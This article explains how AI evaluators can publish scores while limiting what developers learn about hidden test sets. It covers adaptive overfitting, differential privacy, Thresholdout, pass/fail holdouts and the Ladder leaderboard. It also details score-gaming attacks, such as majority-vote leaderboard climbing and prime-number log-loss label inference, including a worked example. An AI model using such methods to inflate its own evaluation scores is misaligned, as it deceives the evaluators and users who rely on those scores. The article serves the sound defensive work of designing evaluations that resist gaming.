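# Publishing AI evaluation results while limiting what strategic participants can infer

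## What a published score reveals, and to whom

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how safely it behaves. Developers evaluate their own models before release, and universities, government institutes and commercial leaderboards evaluate models from many developers. The published result may be a percentage of correct answers, a place in a ranking or a written judgement about risk. Buyers, researchers and officials rely on these results because few of them can test the models themselves.

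Strategic participants are readers with a stake in future results who change their behaviour in response to what an evaluation reveals. A developer can tune its model to a hidden test by watching how its score changes, and a company can learn from a competitor's score how far ahead or behind it is. Strategic participants need not be dishonest. Picking the better-scoring of two models is ordinary engineering, but repeating it enough times can make a test unreliable. Evaluators can limit what these participants infer by adding noise to scores, publishing fewer of them, sealing the test inside secure hardware or showing the full evidence only to an auditor, but these measures usually also reduce what readers with no stake learn.

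### Scoring a model on a holdout

Most of these measures start from a holdout, or hidden test set, of n examples that the evaluator keeps from developers and uses only to score their models. A developer makes a submission by sending in one model for scoring. The evaluator runs it on all n examples and reports the fraction the model gets right.

That fraction is an estimate of the model's true score, which is the score it would get on unlimited fresh examples of the same kind. Nobody can observe the true score directly. *New Report*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, makes the same distinction between "benchmark accuracy", on the questions in the test, and "generalized accuracy", across the wider universe of similar questions. It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

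If the developer settled on the model before seeing any score, and the examples are an independent random sample, the two numbers will be close for the same reason that a good opinion poll comes close to the electorate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of probability theory, puts a figure on it. For any error α,

P( |published score − true score| ≥ α ) ≤ 2e^(−2nα²).

For a holdout of 1,000 examples and an error of five percentage points (α = 0.05), the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0025 = −5, and 2e^(−5) is about 0.0135. The chance that the score misses the true score by five points or more is therefore at most about 1.35 per cent, however large or unusual the model.

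An evaluator can score many models with relatively few extra examples, provided that developers fix the whole list of models in advance. The chance that at least one of k scores is badly off is at most k times the chance for a single score. To keep that chance within 1.35 per cent across 1,000 models, the evaluator needs about 2,400 examples, compared with 1,000 for a single model.

### When earlier scores guide later models

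The reasoning above assumes that the model has no connection with the particular examples in the holdout. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions of a model, each with a true score of 80 per cent, and submits them all to the 1,000-example test. The scores will vary by a little over one point either way through luck alone, and the best of the twenty will typically be above 82. The developer keeps that version and builds the next twenty on it. These inherit some of its lucky answers, and the developer again keeps the best, so the published score rises while the true score may not change. Adaptive overfitting is this rise of test scores above true scores, which happens because developers use earlier scores on the same test to choose later models.

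Statisticians knew the danger of reusing data before machine learning made it routine. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1983 simulation by David Freedman in which an analyst selects the variables that look significant in a dataset and then runs a regression on the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even where none exist.

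Multiplying by k no longer works, because there is no fixed list of k models. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 different values, and the developer might respond to each with a different second model. A guarantee for the second submission has to cover all 1,001 possibilities, which gives a bound of 1,001 × 0.0135, or about 13.5. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, this bound is uninformative, though the second score may still be accurate. Dwork and colleagues use the same counting to help the evaluator. If the evaluator can give fewer distinct answers, the guarantee has to cover fewer possible next models.

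According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), if an evaluator reveals k accuracy scores on n questions with two possible answers, a participant can in the worst case build a model whose test score exceeds its true score by an amount of order √(k/n). With 100 submissions and 1,000 questions, that is about 0.32, ignoring a constant factor. If the 100 models were fixed in advance, the comparable quantity, √(ln k / n), would be about 0.07. Reaching the worst case takes a deliberate attack on the leaderboard.

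People often confuse adaptive overfitting with contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends withholding a large proportion of any test set because developers can use even a partial release to generate similar training material. The evaluator can then compare scores on the published and withheld parts. A model that does much better on the published part was probably trained on it.

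Hiding test data addresses only contamination. NIST (2026) describes a new programme, AI Technology Evaluation, that scores volunteers' models on blind data in a sequestered environment so that the questions cannot leak into training sets. But a developer who gets a score back still learns something about the hidden data. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that developers can use scores to adapt their models to a test set even when it is hidden and there is no contamination. Detecting this adaptation requires examples that have not been used in any earlier score.

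### Learning the test and learning the competition

A participant can infer two quite different things from a release, the content of the test and the standing of a rival.

Publishing only an overall score can still reveal a test's answers. In a true-or-false competition where participants see the questions but not the answers, and the organiser publishes exact scores, a participant can change its answer to question 17, leave the rest alone and resubmit. On a test of n questions, the score rises by 1/n if the new answer is right and falls by 1/n if the old one was. Repeating this for each question would reveal the complete answer key to a thousand-question test in about a thousand submissions. Developers of language models rarely test answers one at a time like this, and often cannot see the questions, but any change they keep because the score went up reflects a little of the same information.

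A published score can show where a developer stands against its competitors, even to readers who don't know the test questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit within NIST, publishes assessments of Chinese models. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but behind the leading American ones. CAISI put the gap at about eight months for DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek had conceded a gap of only three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. An American competitor planning its next release could read either estimate as the length of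 its lead, though eight months is more than double the low end of DeepSeek's range. Race models, which use game theory to study competitors who trade safety for speed, address whether such knowledge makes companies hurry or relax.

A score can reveal information about the test to the developer who submitted the model, and information about the model to that developer's rivals. Either can happen without the other. If an evaluator sends the score privately to the developer, the developer learns about the test but its rivals learn nothing. If the evaluator instead publishes a ranking once, after retiring the test, every rival learns how the models compare, but no one can use the ranking to tune a model to that test.

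### The readers of a result

ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Developers need the most detail, because an engineer can't tell what to fix from a score of 71 per cent alone. Useful feedback covers which tasks failed, under what settings, and what vulnerabilities the testers found, but the same details are also the most helpful for tuning a model to the test.

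Users want to know whether one model beats another at work like theirs, so they need the margin of error and the test conditions. In ISED's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 74 to 89. Another model might score 87 only because of which questions were chosen. Regulators must decide whether a system is safe enough to allow, so they need the absolute level of a danger more than a ranking. They also need to know the evaluator's method and any conflict of interest, and they can receive sensitive material, such as working attack techniques, that should not appear in a public report.

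ISED's list omits rivals. To accept a result, they need only assurance that everyone took the same test on the same terms. They would also like to know how large the gap is, how fast it is closing and what produced it. Every rival is also a developer, and often a customer, so an evaluator cannot publish a fact for users without also revealing it to rivals.

### Measuring the leak with differential privacy

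Differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect personal data, gives an exact measure of leakage about individual test questions. Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, list Google, Apple and Microsoft among its early adopters, and the US Census Bureau applied it to the 2020 census. In a holdout, each test example takes the place of a person's census record.

A procedure M that takes in a dataset and publishes an output is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

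P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

Changing one record alters the probability of any published output by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy loss. A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution whatever the data, so nobody learns anything from it.

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by Ted on a privacy researcher's blog, illustrates the definition with a survey about drug use. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. A drug user then answers yes with probability 75 per cent and a non-user with probability 25 per cent. The ratio is three, so ε is the natural logarithm of three, about 1.1. No single answer proves whether the respondent uses drugs, but with a thousand answers the surveyor can subtract the expected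 number of random replies and estimate the true proportion of users.

Suppose an observer knows every answer in a holdout except one, which is equally likely to be A or B. The prior odds of A are then 1 to 1. After a release, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the published output is if the answer is A than if it is B. *What does ε-differential privacy mean?* points out that differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. With ε = 1 the cap is about 2.72, so the odds can rise to at most 2.72 to 1, and the probability of A can rise to at most 2.72/3.72, or 73 per cent, and fall no lower than 27 per cent. An exact score would let the same observer work out the missing answer by subtraction. Large values of ε protect much less. Ted calculates that at ε = 5 a suspicion of 10 per cent can grow to 94 per cent.

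To achieve a given ε, the evaluator first works out the statistic's sensitivity, Δ, the most that one record can change it. For a score on n examples Δ is 1/n, because swapping one example turns at most one right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. The Laplace mechanism then adds a random number z drawn from the density

(1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b), with b = Δ/ε.

The noise distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Changing one record shifts the noisy score's distribution by at most Δ, which changes its density at any point by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires. The average size of the noise is b, which is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point, for 1,000 examples and ε = 1. Rounding the noisy score, or analysing it in any other way that doesn't go back to the data, cannot weaken the guarantee.

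Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. Two releases with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂, and Dwork and colleagues stress that this bound holds even when someone chooses the second query after seeing the first answer. They also prove that the same guarantee limits adaptive overfitting. An evaluator can therefore fix a privacy budget, the total ε allowed for all releases from one dataset. Spreading a budget of 1 over 100 scores leaves 0.01 for each, and on 1,000 examples the average noise grows to ten percentage points. Using a sharper theorem, the evaluator can reduce the noise to between five and six points by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the stated loss.

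These protections do little to conceal a rival's standing. With a single release at ε = 1 on 1,000 examples, the noise exceeds one percentage point less than once in 20,000 times, so a five-point lead is still easy to see. This is because the guarantee covers only one record at a time. Bailie and Gong show that when two datasets differ in m records, the permitted factor grows to e^(mε), and a model's overall accuracy depends on all 1,000 records. To hide the lead at ε = 1, an evaluator would have to treat all of a model's results as one record. The sensitivity would then be the full range of the score, and the noise would average 100 percentage points, so users could no longer compare the models either.

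## The reusable holdout and its noisy answers

Adding noise to every score quickly makes the scores useless, because they all draw on the same privacy budget. In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm that uses less of the budget. It compares a model's score on the hidden holdout with its score on data the developer already has, and reveals new information about the holdout only when the two differ by more than a threshold. They call this a reusable holdout because a developer can consult it many times, using earlier answers to choose each new model, without the adaptive overfitting that an ordinary holdout allows.

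### The algorithm step by step

Thresholdout uses a training set, which the developer can access in full, and a holdout of n examples, which only the algorithm can access. The evaluator first sets a threshold T for how far apart the training and holdout scores may lie, a noise scale σ, and a budget B, which is a count of disagreements. B differs from the privacy budget ε but helps to determine it.

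The developer sends a query, a rule φ that gives each example a value between 0 and 1. To measure a model's accuracy, the developer sets φ to 1 for examples the model answers correctly and 0 for the rest, so the average of φ over a dataset is the model's score on that dataset. Each leaderboard submission is one such query, and k is the number of queries. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Before the first query, it draws a random number γ from a Laplace distribution of scale 2σ and sets a noisy threshold, T + γ.
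2. When a query arrives, it checks the budget. If B has reached zero, it refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise it computes the average of φ on the training set and on the holdout, and takes the difference, ignoring the sign.
4. It draws fresh noise η of scale 4σ and compares the difference with T + γ + η.
5. If the difference is no larger, it returns the training average with no noise at all.
6. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise ξ of scale σ, reduces B by one and draws a new γ.

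Suppose T is 0.04 and a model scores 84 per cent on the training set and 82 on the holdout. Unless the noise is large, the developer receives 84, which it could have computed itself. It learns only that the holdout score is not far off. Another model, which has memorised much of the training set, scores 97 per cent there and 81 on the holdout. The developer receives something like 81.6, and the evaluator can report one fewer disagreement in future.

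### Why agreements cost so little

Each agreement still reveals one bit about the holdout, and a thousand bits could add up to a large privacy loss. Thresholdout avoids this with the sparse vector technique, an existing differential privacy tool. The technique compares a long series of statistics with a threshold and incurs a privacy loss only for those that exceed it.

The saving comes from using one draw of γ for a whole run of agreements. If someone changed a single holdout example, each difference in a run of 500 agreements would move by at most 1/n. If γ were also larger by 1/n, all 500 differences would still be under the threshold, and the developer would receive the same answers. One shift of 1/n in γ is therefore enough to keep the answers the same over a run of any length. For Laplace noise of scale 2σ, that shift changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)).

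When a disagreement ends the run, its own noise η may have to shift by 2/n, to offset both the higher threshold and the change in the difference itself. Since η has twice the scale of γ, this adds another factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)). The run and the disagreement together have a privacy loss of 1/(σn). Releasing the noisy holdout average adds a further 1/(σn), because that average has sensitivity 1/n and its noise has scale σ. Each disagreement thus costs 2/(σn) in total, and B of them cost

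ε = 2B/(σn).

With n = 10,000, B = 50 and σ = 0.02, this is 100/200, so ε = 0.5. The number of agreements does not appear in the formula.

However, these settings would work badly in practice. The noise on a released holdout score averages only two percentage points, but γ averages four and η averages eight. With T = 0.04, even a first query whose training and holdout averages were identical would count as a disagreement about one time in three. False alarms alone would use up the 50 disagreements within a few hundred queries. Cutting σ to 0.002 would make the comparison reliable but raise ε to 5.

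### From privacy to accuracy

ε limits how much the answers reveal about any one holdout example. To show that the answers are also accurate, Dwork and colleagues use a transfer theorem: if a procedure is differentially private and its answers are close to the holdout averages, then its answers are also close to the true scores.

Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, give a short argument for a developer who uses private answers to choose one model. Take any example x in the holdout and replace it with a fresh one. Differential privacy ensures that the probability of the developer choosing any particular model changes by a factor of at most e^ε. But x is now outside the holdout, so it is a fresh example for whichever model the developer chooses. The probability that the chosen model answers x correctly in the original holdout is therefore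 at most e^ε times the probability that it answers a fresh example correctly. Averaging over all n examples gives

expected holdout score ≤ e^ε × expected true score.

The same reasoning in reverse limits how far the holdout score can fall below the true score. The expected gap is at most e^ε − 1, which is close to ε when ε is small. This bound is about five percentage points at ε = 0.05, but 65 points at ε = 0.5, the value in the example above, which is too loose to be useful. With the same B and σ, the evaluator would need 100,000 examples to bring ε down to 0.05.

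The argument holds however the developer uses the answers, because processing them further adds no privacy loss. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that this property, together with the rule for adding up privacy losses, lets designers build interactive private algorithms from separate parts.

A procedure with a small average gap could still occasionally be very wrong. Bassily and colleagues rule this out with a thought experiment. Suppose the procedure fails one time in twenty and is run on twenty independent holdouts, and a monitor with access to the true scores picks out the worst error among all the answers. The monitor would find a failure about 64 per cent of the time. But it only processes private answers, so its choice is private too, and an extended version of the averaging argument shows that it cannot find large errors that often. The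 procedure must therefore fail less often than one time in twenty.

This proof also reduced the number of examples an evaluator needs. An earlier paper by Dwork's group required about √k/α^2.5 examples to answer k adaptive queries with error α, and Bassily and colleagues lowered that to about √k/α². For an error of five percentage points, this reduces the number of examples by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants and logarithms.

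### An experiment with random labels

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 artificial examples, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a label of +1 or −1 assigned at random. They used half of the examples as the training set and half as the holdout. Because the labels were unrelated to the attributes, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

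A simulated developer then followed a common procedure. It measured how strongly each attribute correlated with the label on the training set and again on the holdout. It kept only attributes whose two correlations had the same sign and were both at least 0.01 in size, the typical size of a chance correlation in 10,000 examples. It then built a classifier in which the 500 attributes with the strongest training correlations each voted for a label. With an ordinary holdout, this classifier scored over 63 per cent on both the training set and the holdout, though it could expect only 50 per cent on fresh data.

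About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the check by luck, and their correlation with the label in the holdout averages about 0.015. One such attribute is useless for prediction, but together the 500 shift the vote towards the correct label by 0.015 × √500, or about 0.34 standard deviations, which explains why the classifier gets 63 per cent of the holdout labels right. The developer had never trained on the holdout, and had only used it to check attributes one at a time and then to score the finished classifier. Cross-validation, which repeats an analysis over different splits of the data, would not have helped, because the same examples would still have served for both steps.

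Dwork and colleagues then repeated the procedure using Thresholdout with a threshold of T = 0.04. Chance correlations of about 0.01 seldom differ by as much as 0.04 between two datasets, so Thresholdout usually returned the training figure, and the developer could not tell which attributes happened to look predictive on the holdout. The resulting classifier showed essentially no overfitting to the holdout, so its accuracy there matched the 50 per cent expected on fresh data. Thresholdout's reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points, because the algorithm returns the training score whenever it is within the threshold of the holdout score.

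In another version of the experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. The developer still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the protection against chance patterns had not hidden the real ones. But both tests used simple artificial data, and Dwork and colleagues set the parameters lower than their proof requires. The results show that Thresholdout can prevent overfitting where its guarantee does not apply, at least against this procedure.

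### The price of adaptive queries

Thresholdout reduces privacy loss most when the developer rarely overfits. If the training and holdout scores disagree on nearly every query, the evaluator releases a noisy holdout score each time, and privacy loss grows with the square root of the number of queries.

The square root appears because, under the sharper composition theorem, the total privacy loss from k noisy answers grows roughly with √k. To keep the total loss to ε, an evaluator has to add noise of about √k/(nε) to each answer. For an overall error of α, both the noise and ε have to be about α. Setting √k/(nα) equal to α gives n = √k/α². The table compares this with the two alternatives that Bassily and colleagues discuss, leaving out constants and, for noisy answers, logarithms.

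| Queries and answers | Examples needed | With k = 10,000 and α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries fixed in advance, exact answers | ln k/α² | about 3,700 |
| Adaptive queries, noisy answers | √k/α² | 40,000 |
| Adaptive queries, exact answers | k/α² | 4 million |

Thresholdout's own guarantee has B in place of k under the square root, and the total number of queries enters only as a logarithm. In principle, a developer could send a number of queries exponential in n, as long as the number of disagreements grows more slowly than n².

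A cleverer algorithm cannot do much better against a hostile developer. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) describes an attacker who knows the population from which the evaluator drew the holdout, but not which examples it drew. The attacker sends about n² queries based on a fingerprinting code, a method for marking copies of a film so that the distributor can trace a pirated copy to its buyer. If the evaluator answers accurately, the attacker can use the answers to identify one holdout example. The attacker leaves that example out of later queries and repeats the process until it has identified nearly all of them. The evaluator's answers then depend only on the few examples the attacker hasn't identified, and the attacker can easily find a query that the evaluator will answer very inaccurately.

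The whole attack takes about n³ queries and uses encryption to stop the evaluator from working out a query's values on examples outside its holdout. Hardt and Ullman conclude that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no algorithm with a practical running time can stay accurate for that many adaptive queries. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, reduced the number to the order of n² with a code that adapts as it exposes each example. Noisy answers already allow roughly n² queries at a fixed error, which nearly matches this limit, so the square root is unavoidable in the worst case. Steinke and Ullman also show that unlimited computing power does not help the evaluator if each example has about n² attributes.

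For a holdout of 10,000 examples, n² queries is 100 million. Few developers would send that many, know the population exactly or encrypt their queries. The lower bounds rule out a universal guarantee, but they don't show how well a noisy holdout works against developers who are only trying to improve a model.

### Guarantees at realistic sizes

An evaluator can also avoid the problem by never reusing data. It splits the holdout into k parts and scores each query on a different part. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to k, so noisy answers need fewer examples once k is large enough. For holdouts of realistic size, though, which method needs fewer depends on the constants that the table leaves out.

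For 1,000 queries, a budget of 50 disagreements, an error of ten percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, the formulas that Dwork and colleagues prove for Thresholdout give a noise scale of about 0.00009 and a holdout of about 87 million examples. If the holdout is instead split so that each query gets its own part, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 530 examples per query, or 530,000 altogether. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use, but an evaluator who departs from them loses the guarantee.

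Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020) found the same problem across this line of research in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*. Even after they tightened the existing bounds, noisy answers beat splitting the data only when both the dataset and the number of queries were large. They also discuss a 2018 attempt by Alexej Gossmann and colleagues to test binary classifiers with a version of Thresholdout, and say its bounds need "unrealistically large" datasets.

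Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* that the research had so far had little practical impact, and gave these weak bounds as a major reason. They improved the constants with a different proof of the transfer theorem. They imagine drawing a new holdout, after the developer has all its answers, from among those that could have produced the same answers, in proportion to how likely each one is. Answers that are reliably close to the original holdout average must also be close to the average over all these possible holdouts, and differential privacy keeps that average near the true score. The new bounds beat splitting at much smaller dataset sizes than earlier bounds did, though they still assume a worst-case developer.

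In tests, Thresholdout does far better than its proofs guarantee. Rogers and colleagues sent it up to 40,000 queries, of which about 200 exploited earlier answers. With more than 5,000 examples, it answered all 40,000 to within ten points, although the best available proofs guaranteed nothing useful at those sizes. The experimenters could measure the errors because they had created the data. An evaluator with a real test cannot observe true scores, so it would have to trust that its developers behave like the simulated developer.

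Rogers and colleagues propose Guess and Check to close this gap. The evaluator sets aside part of its data. For each query, it uses the rest to produce an estimate and a margin of error by any method, including Thresholdout, and then checks the estimate against the reserved part. If the estimate passes, the evaluator releases it with the claimed margin. Otherwise, it releases a rounded score from the reserved data and makes later checks stricter to account for what this has revealed. The margins are valid whatever the developer does, and they stay narrow if few checks fail. In the simulations, Guess and Check beat splitting when there were about 2,000 examples or more.

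### When the budget runs out

After the last permitted disagreement, Thresholdout stops answering, even for a model that has not overfitted. The evaluator then has to collect a new holdout, which may be expensive if experts have to write the questions. Guess and Check has no such fixed limit, but its margins can widen until the developer can learn nothing from them.

On a shared leaderboard, one developer could exhaust the budget for everybody, on purpose or by submitting a series of badly overfitted models. Giving each developer a separate budget prevents this, but the privacy losses still add up if the evaluator publishes the answers. In the earlier example, ten developers with 50 disagreements each would raise the total ε from 0.5 to 5. Reporting many scores for each submission also means answering many queries at once.

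The comparison with a training set is also difficult in AI evaluation because an evaluator rarely has the developer's training data. Dwork and colleagues note that their guarantee holds wherever the candidate score comes from. An evaluator could therefore publish some of its questions and compare scores on those with scores on the hidden ones, or ask developers to predict their own scores. But a model trained on the published questions would score higher on them every time, so each submission would use up another of the disagreements the method allows.

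Readers of the results also lose precision. When the scores agree, the published figure comes from the training set or the public questions, and it can differ from the holdout score by about T. With a threshold of four points, two models three points apart on the holdout could appear in the wrong order. A buyer could not rely on such a ranking, and a rival could not tell whether it was slightly ahead or behind, though both could still see a lead of fifteen points.

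### Answering only pass or fail

An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model meets a standard can reveal much less. *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes that the holdout return only pass or fail for each test, never a score. The developer may explore its own data freely and submit candidates up to a fixed limit, but it must stop once a small number have passed.

If the developer stops at the first pass, adaptivity does no harm. Every earlier answer was "fail", so the developer could have listed its candidates in advance by assuming that each one would fail. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most k × p, where k is the number of tests and p is the chance that a single unworthy candidate passes. If the developer may continue until c candidates have passed, more sequences of answers are possible, and Nakkiran and Błasiok prove that the chance of any false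 pass is at most k^c × p.

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model's true score is above 80 per cent, and passes only models that score more than 85 per cent on the holdout. It allows up to 1,000 tests and accepts a 5 per cent risk of certifying any model that falls short. By Hoeffding's inequality, it needs about 2,000 examples if it stops testing after one model passes, and about 4,700 if it stops after three pass. An ordinary benchmark can be that large.

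The method suits searches in which most candidates fail. Nakkiran and Błasiok point out that Thresholdout would soon become unusable in such searches, because each overfitted candidate uses up part of Thresholdout's budget. Their bound also covers the opposite case, in which the evaluator stops after a few failures. Dwork and colleagues had already used the same kind of counting in the SparseValidate algorithm. The Ladder, a rule for competition leaderboards, also relies on it.

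Under this scheme, an engineer whose model fails can't tell whether it missed the standard by one point or by thirty. Buyers can't compare two models that both passed, and rivals can't tell how far apart they are. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a separate small holdout for measuring the candidates that pass. Publishing those measurements lets buyers compare the models, but it also shows rivals the gap between them.

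## The Ladder, a leaderboard that reports only clear improvements

A pass or fail result gives competition entrants too little information, because they want to see how their models rank while still improving them. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, therefore scores every submission and ranks teams by their best result so far. Blum and Hardt (2015) showed in *The Ladder* that an entrant can climb such a leaderboard by submitting random guesses. They proposed a rule, also called the Ladder, that publishes a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best.

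### How Kaggle scores a submission

In a typical competition, entrants receive a training set with answers and a test set without them. A submission is a list of predicted answers for the whole test set. Kaggle splits the test set into a public part and a private part, and does not reveal which examples are in which. It scores submissions on the public part throughout the competition and uses the private part once, at the end, to decide the winners. In the Photo Quality Prediction competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the public part had 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples.

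The split protects the prize, but the public leaderboard can still become misleading while the competition runs. Kaggle defends against this mainly by limiting how often a team may submit and, to some extent, by rounding scores, usually to five decimal places. According to Packt's *snooping on the leaderboard*, Kaggle also withholds the test data in some competitions, and entrants submit code that produces the answers.

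### Random guesses and a majority vote

Suppose the public part has n = 10,000 true-or-false questions, and an entrant who knows nothing about the subject submits k = 400 lists of random answers. The lists score about 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The entrant keeps the lists that score above half and reverses every answer in the others, so a list that scored 49.6 per cent now scores 50.4. All 400 lists now score above chance on these particular questions, by an average of 0.4 points.

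The entrant then builds a final list by taking the majority answer to each question. On average, about 201.6 of the 400 votes on each question are right, compared with 200 by chance. The count has a standard deviation of about 10 votes, so the lead of 1.6 votes is 0.16 standard deviations. That is enough for the majority to be right on about 56 per cent of the questions. On new questions the final list is still right only half the time, because the entrant has learned nothing about the subject.

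Blum and Hardt's original version discards the lists that score below half, which would give about 54.5 per cent here. Hardt's published code for *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reverses those lists instead, so it uses every submission. In both versions, the final list's lead over chance grows in proportion to √(k/n), the same rate as the worst case for any attack on exact scores. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) raised the score on a 1,000-question test from 50 to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

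Kaggle's defences do little against this. The attack works as long as each published score is within about 1/√n of the exact one, so rounding to five decimal places would interfere with it only if the test had more than ten billion examples. Withholding the test data does not prevent it, because an entrant can submit code that gives each question an arbitrary but fixed answer. A limit on submissions does slow it down, since submitting 400 lists at five a day would take 80 days.

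### What an exact log-loss score gives away

Many competitions ask for probabilities rather than plain answers and score them by log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the entrant gave to the correct answer. Log-loss therefore penalizes a confident wrong answer far more than a hesitant one. Because an entrant can choose each probability freely, a single log-loss score can reveal the answers to several questions.

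*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) does this with prime numbers. The attacker assigns a different prime p to each question and submits p/(1 + p) as the probability that the answer is "yes". A "yes" adds ln((1 + p)/p) to the total loss, and a "no" adds ln(1 + p). The two differ by exactly ln p, so the attacker can work out from the total which primes belong to "yes" answers.

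For five questions with the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, the attacker submits 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. Suppose the correct answers are "no", "yes", "yes", "no" and "yes". The organiser reports a log-loss of about 0.74701. The attacker multiplies this by five, raises e to the negative of that number, and multiplies by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912. This gives 165.003, which is 165 apart from the rounding in the reported log-loss. The only prime factorisation of 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth answers must be "yes".

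A score's precision limits how many answers it can reveal. Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy*, point out that φ significant digits can distinguish only 10^φ scores, while n yes-or-no answers have 2^n combinations. Five digits can therefore identify at most 16 answers. Attackers get around this limit by splitting the test into batches and giving every question outside the current batch a probability of one half, which adds a known constant to the loss. With one submission for every five questions, the 2021 attack recovered all the labels of a 25,000-review film dataset in about 53 milliseconds of computation.

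*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes a similar attack in a real competition on cervical cancer screening. The first stage had 512 test images in three categories. Whitehill mostly worked on six images at a time, choosing probabilities so that each of the 729 possible label combinations gave a distinguishable score. After 98 rounds, he had inferred every label and reached fourth place out of 848 with a log-loss of 0.00000, without training a model. The final ranking included new images, for which he had submitted equal probabilities, and he fell to 225th.

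Adding noise to log-loss slows the attack but does not necessarily stop it. Log-loss has no upper limit, so an attacker can submit probabilities so extreme that one wrong answer changes the score by more than the noise does. With noise of up to 1 in either direction, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues could still recover six labels from one score. The Ladder's guarantee assumes scores stay within a fixed range, so an organiser using log-loss with it has to cap the loss.

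### The algorithm and its step size

The Ladder keeps one number R for each entrant, the published record. Blum and Hardt define the Ladder for error rates (the share of answers that are wrong), so a lower R is better. The organiser chooses a step size η in advance, and the algorithm runs as follows.

1. It measures the first submission's error rate on the holdout, rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as R.
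2. It measures the error rate of each later submission without publishing it.
3. If the new error rate is lower than R by more than η, it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of η and publishes that as the new R.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old R again.

With η = 0.01, four submissions that improve steadily produce only one update.

| Submission | Measured error rate | Rate needed for an update | Published |
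|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | any | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.295 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.292 | below 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.288 | below 0.29 | 0.29 |

After the second submission, the entrant can't tell whether the model improved by half a point or got much worse. A fifth submission would need an error rate below 0.28 to change the record again.

The majority-vote attack depends on knowing which random lists are slightly better than chance, and the Ladder hides this. In the example with 10,000 questions, the first random list will usually set the record at 0.50. A later list then needs an error rate below 0.49, two standard deviations better than chance, which happens about once in 44 attempts. Once the record is 0.49, the next update requires a list four standard deviations better than chance, which happens about once in 30,000 attempts. After 400 submissions, the attacker will typically have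 found only one of the many lucky lists that a majority vote needs.

### Why few updates mean little leakage

Every update lowers R by at least η, and an error rate cannot go below zero, so there can be at most about 1/η updates however many submissions an entrant makes. Between updates the entrant sees the same number again and again. To describe everything the entrant has learned from the holdout, it is enough to list which submissions caused an update and what the new records were. Blum and Hardt show that this takes at most

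B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η)

bits. For 1,000 submissions and η = 0.05, B is about 360. Exact scores for 1,000 submissions on a 50,000-example holdout could take up to about 15,600 bits.

If all the feedback fits into B bits, an entrant following any fixed strategy can arrive at no more than 2^B different models. As with pass-or-fail answers, multiplying Hoeffding's bound by the number of possible models covers them all. The chance that any one of them has a holdout error rate more than t away from its true error rate is at most

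2^B × 2e^(−2t²n).

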